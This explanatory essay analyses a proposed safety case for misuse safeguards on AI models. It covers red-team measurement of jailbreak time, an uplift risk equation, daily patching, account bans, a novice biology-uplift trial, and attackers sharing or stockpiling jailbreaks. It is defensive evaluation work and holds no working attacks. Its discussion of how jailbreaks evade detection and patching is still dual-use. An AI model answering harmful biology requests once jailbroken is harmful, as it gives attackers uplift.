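Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to harm, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The red teamers can take the requests in any order, but a real novice would need particular answers at particular times. The test therefore probably makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than overstating their strength.

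Bans need a separate test, because people who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer lets the red teamers keep working, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. Another red team, which only tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, measures how much time to add. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

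These curves show how long it takes to get answers, but the developer also needs to know whether the time required would deter anyone. Experts therefore estimate a time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of time, and a willingness-to-pay distribution, measured in time, which describes how long novices keep going before they give up.

The central equation connects the red team's results to the time-cost curve:

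p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered and Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, so r/Q is the time the work would take without them. E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. p_pre and p_post are the time-cost curves for the assistant without and with safeguards. A novice who faces the safeguards reaches the same chance of success as one who doesn't, but E(r) later. For example, 30 requests at three a day take ten days. If the safeguards add 15 days, the novice has the chance on day 25 that they would otherwise have had on day 10.

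In this model, the safeguards never stop a novice who is willing to keep trying long enough. They reduce risk only by adding time, during which some novices give up.

The yearly risk is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one and f(t) is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The integral averages the chance of success over novices who persist for different lengths of time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

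The printed equation for the risk with no assistant mistakenly uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards. By the definitions, it should use p_none, the curve for a world without the assistant. As printed, the equation would make any safeguarded assistant look harmless, because p_post is never higher than p_pre and so the uplift could never be above zero.

### Testing the daily patch

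Daily patching is hard to test realistically. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get every request in the set answered in one afternoon, before any patch arrives. Clymer and colleagues think a real novice would benefit from only a few answers a day, because the novice would spend the rest of the day on other parts of the attempt. In Appendix A they therefore have the developer patch every 24 hours or after a fixed number of answered requests, whichever comes first. Their example uses three requests, the most that its hypothetical experts think a novice could use in a day.

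Red teamers may also find too few jailbreaks for the developer to see much of the patching in practice. In that case, Appendix A suggests testing the patching separately. The developer edits one jailbreak into several versions and gives each to a different red teamer, as if each had found their own. This allows several trials of the patching from one discovery.

A test like this could also measure replacement time if the developer recorded how long each red teamer took to get answers again after the patch. The developer is hypothetical, so there are no results, but any company with a red team and a quick way to retrain its classifiers could run the test.

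### Sixty requests at three a day

A small example shows how search time and patching speed combine. Suppose that a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. With safeguards, they have to search for S days to find a jailbreak, which then works for L days before a patch stops it. They need 20/L jailbreaks, so

total time = 20 + S × 20/L

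The last column of the table adds the assumption that half of the novices still trying give up every 40 days. It compares the number who get all 60 answers with the number who would get them without safeguards.

| Days to find a jailbreak (S) | Days it works (L) | Jailbreaks needed | Total days | Novices who get all the answers, relative to no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | | 0 | 20 | 100% |
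| 5 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 120 | 18% |

All these numbers are illustrative. Only the ratio of S to L affects the total, so a developer gains as much from halving the life of a jailbreak as from doubling the time it takes to find one. This is equivalent to the availability model in the first section. A novice who spends five days searching for each day of use has a working jailbreak one-sixth of the time, so the work takes six times as long as it would with uninterrupted access.

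Daily patching is very effective in the last row because each jailbreak takes much longer to find than it lasts. If a novice needs only a day to find the next one, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5, daily patching doubles the total time but prevents fewer than a third of the attempts. The formula also fails for long-lived jailbreaks, because nobody can search for a fraction of one. If a jailbreak works for 20 days or more, the delay is one search of S days.

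Bans add to S. If the novice loses three accounts in each search, and needs a day to get each new one past the identity checks, then S rises from five days to eight and the total in the last row rises from 120 days to 180.

A jailbreak lasts only one day if the developer notices it that day. In Clymer and colleagues' model, the developer learns about jailbreaks from the output classifiers, the internet and its bounty programme. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers and that its owner keeps private may not show up in any of these.

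### A month to respond

The daily patch deals with individual jailbreaks. If the developer's tests suggest that risk is rising towards the threshold, it also promises to act within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline an arbitrary placeholder, and ran a simulation to check whether it would be fast enough.

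In the simulation, novices start attempts at random times. Once a universal jailbreak appears, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. A novice who is partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at a faster pace. Annual risk rises quickly and eventually levels off at a higher value. With the example parameters, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who takes nearly two months to notice the jailbreak is still fast enough if they respond within a month of noticing.

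The three-month delay depends on how long attempts take and how far the threshold lies above the starting risk, and both are guesses. A developer who expects attempts to take weeks instead of months would calculate a shorter delay. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely known.

The simulation's pseudo-code never patches the jailbreak, so the jailbreak keeps working to the end. The simulation therefore shows how long the developer has before the risk crosses the threshold, but not how fast the risk falls after a response. This could be important, because a novice in the example above needs only 20 days of access. If the jailbreak works for a month, a novice who starts in the first ten days can get all 60 answers before the developer patches it, and can finish any remaining work afterwards.

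### The links that a patch doesn't touch

Even with all the answers, a novice usually needs materials, practical skill and time to cause physical harm, and has to avoid detection throughout. These are also links in the chain, and patching a safeguard doesn't break any of them. A novice who loses a jailbreak keeps the materials they have bought and the skills they have practised, and any other jailbreak that gives the same answers can replace the lost one.

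Detection is a partial exception, because searching for a new jailbreak produces blocked requests that the developer can investigate. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of identifying the novice and reporting them to the police during each search. Someone who needs two jailbreaks would go unreported 90% of the time, but someone who needs 20 would go unreported only 36% of the time. Fast patching would then make a report more likely as well as delay the novice.

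The other links also limit how much risk a jailbreak adds. If hardly any novices could do the practical work even with perfect advice, a jailbreak adds little risk, so patching it does little to reduce risk. Red-team results don't show whether this is true. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should instead measure how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what ordinary tools already allow.

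The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence, in a real biology laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

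Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly every step. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

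The trial roughly compares p_none with p_pre, because the models had no classifiers, although they presumably still had their refusal training. The pooled estimate for the core sequence is a factor of 1.32, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% to 8.7%. Perfect safeguards would then prevent about two completions in every 100 attempts, and about seven would happen anyway. At the top of the interval, a factor of 2.35, they would prevent about nine.

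### How much the trial can tell us

The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result rules out a very large effect but is consistent with either a modest one or none.

The trial also left out some of the links. Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to buy anything or set anything up, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The completion rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in a real attempt. But participants worked only four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker would work longer and prepare more.

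The bigger problem is that the trial used the best models of mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial with the models of 2026. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the reflections of one of the trial's researchers, who points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. So a large advantage on written tests had led to very little benefit in the laboratory. Newer models might be better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work, but higher test scores alone wouldn't show it.

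Larger studies stop earlier in the chain. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with a model's help and 67 experts judged the plans, but nobody carried them out. That is the right design for measuring what people can learn in a conversation, but it can't measure what happens afterwards.

Forecasters also expect the other links to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This may be partly because such outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices. But a twofold increase is still a lot, and the same forecasters had overestimated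 the trial's results. Before the results were known, they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence.

### Answers the attacker already has

A software patch can remove an attacker's access to a device, but a safeguard patch can't take back answers the model has already given. In the example with 60 requests, nearly all of the effect of daily patching, including the 100-day delay, depends on the assumption that the novice gains nothing from getting more than three answers a day. If novices could ask all 60 questions on the first day, they would need only one jailbreak. The total would then be 25 days instead of 120, and 92% of them would get through instead of 18%.

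Clymer and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, in this case by setting a high number of useful requests per day. The trial provides some support for the assumption, since participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. People learning practical work run into problems they could not have asked about in advance, so they probably do keep coming back. One request in the safety case may take several prompts, so 23 prompts don't necessarily contradict three requests.

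There is also some evidence against it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain of hacking tasks. It gave them basic skills and some motivation to continue, but helped less with carrying out the later steps. If that is typical, a patch that arrives in the second week comes after the AI has already given much of its help. Safeguards also slowed participants down, much as they do in the model. The AI refused to answer half of the participants at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

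A related weakness is that the equation makes the chance of success depend on the number of requests answered. In the trial, people who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though the estimate is too imprecise to be more than a hint. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Practical skill may depend on things that a count of answers doesn't capture.

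### Shared and saved jailbreaks

The example also assumes that each novice searches for their own jailbreaks. If a novice copies them from someone else, S is close to zero, so the total stays close to 20 days however quickly the developer patches, as long as there is always another jailbreak to copy. *Security Stress Test*, from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model.

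Sharing a jailbreak publicly has a drawback for attackers, because the developer can read public forums too. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use anything a novice could find or buy, so their risk estimate accounts for a public jailbreak at once. Private sharing is more dangerous, since it reduces S without reducing L. This is one reason for the identity checks. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) argues that a safeguard that judges only the text of a request can't be reliable, because a malicious user can copy whatever an honest one would write. It proposes using a trusted credential, which is much harder to copy.

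Some attackers may be holding jailbreaks back. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a toy model in which a saved jailbreak has a half-life, the time in which its chance of still working halves, while the value of using it grows as models improve. With the essay's assumptions, the best time to wait works out at

wait = half-life / 0.69 − doubling time of model capability

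or zero if this is negative. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, waiting pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait about 13 months. Daily patches have little effect on this, because they mostly catch jailbreaks that somebody uses. If enough attackers save their best ones, the jailbreaks a company sees in use make its safeguards look better than they are. It is an argument about incentives, though, and the essay offers no evidence that anyone is doing it.

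### Harms that need few requests

The safety case works best for harms that need weeks of help. In the example, a novice who needs only three answers has five days of searching and one day of use, and no patch arrives in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open question.

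Some cyberattacks probably belong in this group too, even if they take the dozens to hundreds of exchanges that OpenAI expects. The novice in the example can use only three answers a day because other work takes up most of the day. An AI agent that writes and tests code doesn't have that delay and could get through 100 exchanges in a day. The attacker would need one jailbreak that lasts a day, so even a developer who patches every 24 hours would be too late. Only the search time, bans and the target's defences would slow the attack.

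Harms with many different routes are also a problem, because no set of requests can represent every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to harmless work, reasoning that someone who can't get help with it couldn't get help with the others either. The developer would need to justify the choice of task with evidence or expert judgement.

### What the argument depends on

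Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally better than no model. Developers can make cautious guesses to allow for the uncertainty, but if every guess is cautious, they will "cry wolf" and burden themselves for no reason. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents the work, adds that developers have to keep revising a safety case as new jailbreaks appear or the non-AI parts of the path to harm get easier.

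The argument depends heavily on the red-team results, because E(r) comes directly from them. It requires red teamers to be better than the novices on average. This is plausible for hired experts, but a large number of novices can still find something that a small team missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

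The safety case also consists of many claims that all have to hold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite it among several attempts to put numbers on safety cases, and note that high confidence in the main claim of a safety case requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. This one has 11 claims at the lowest level. If the developer were 95% sure of each and the doubts were independent, it could be only 57% sure of all of them together. To be 95% sure overall, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. These figures are only a rough guide because, as Murray and colleagues also point out, the doubts are probably not independent. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) had already found such numbers hard to produce, though they thought that trying to do so improved the argument.

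Murray and colleagues instead estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a success, and ask experts how AI changes these estimates. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed and let AI change only the time an attempt takes. That leaves out the harm a jailbreak could do by leading more people to think an attempt is worth making. If a widely shared jailbreak doubled the number of attempts, the risk would double even if each novice took just as long as before.
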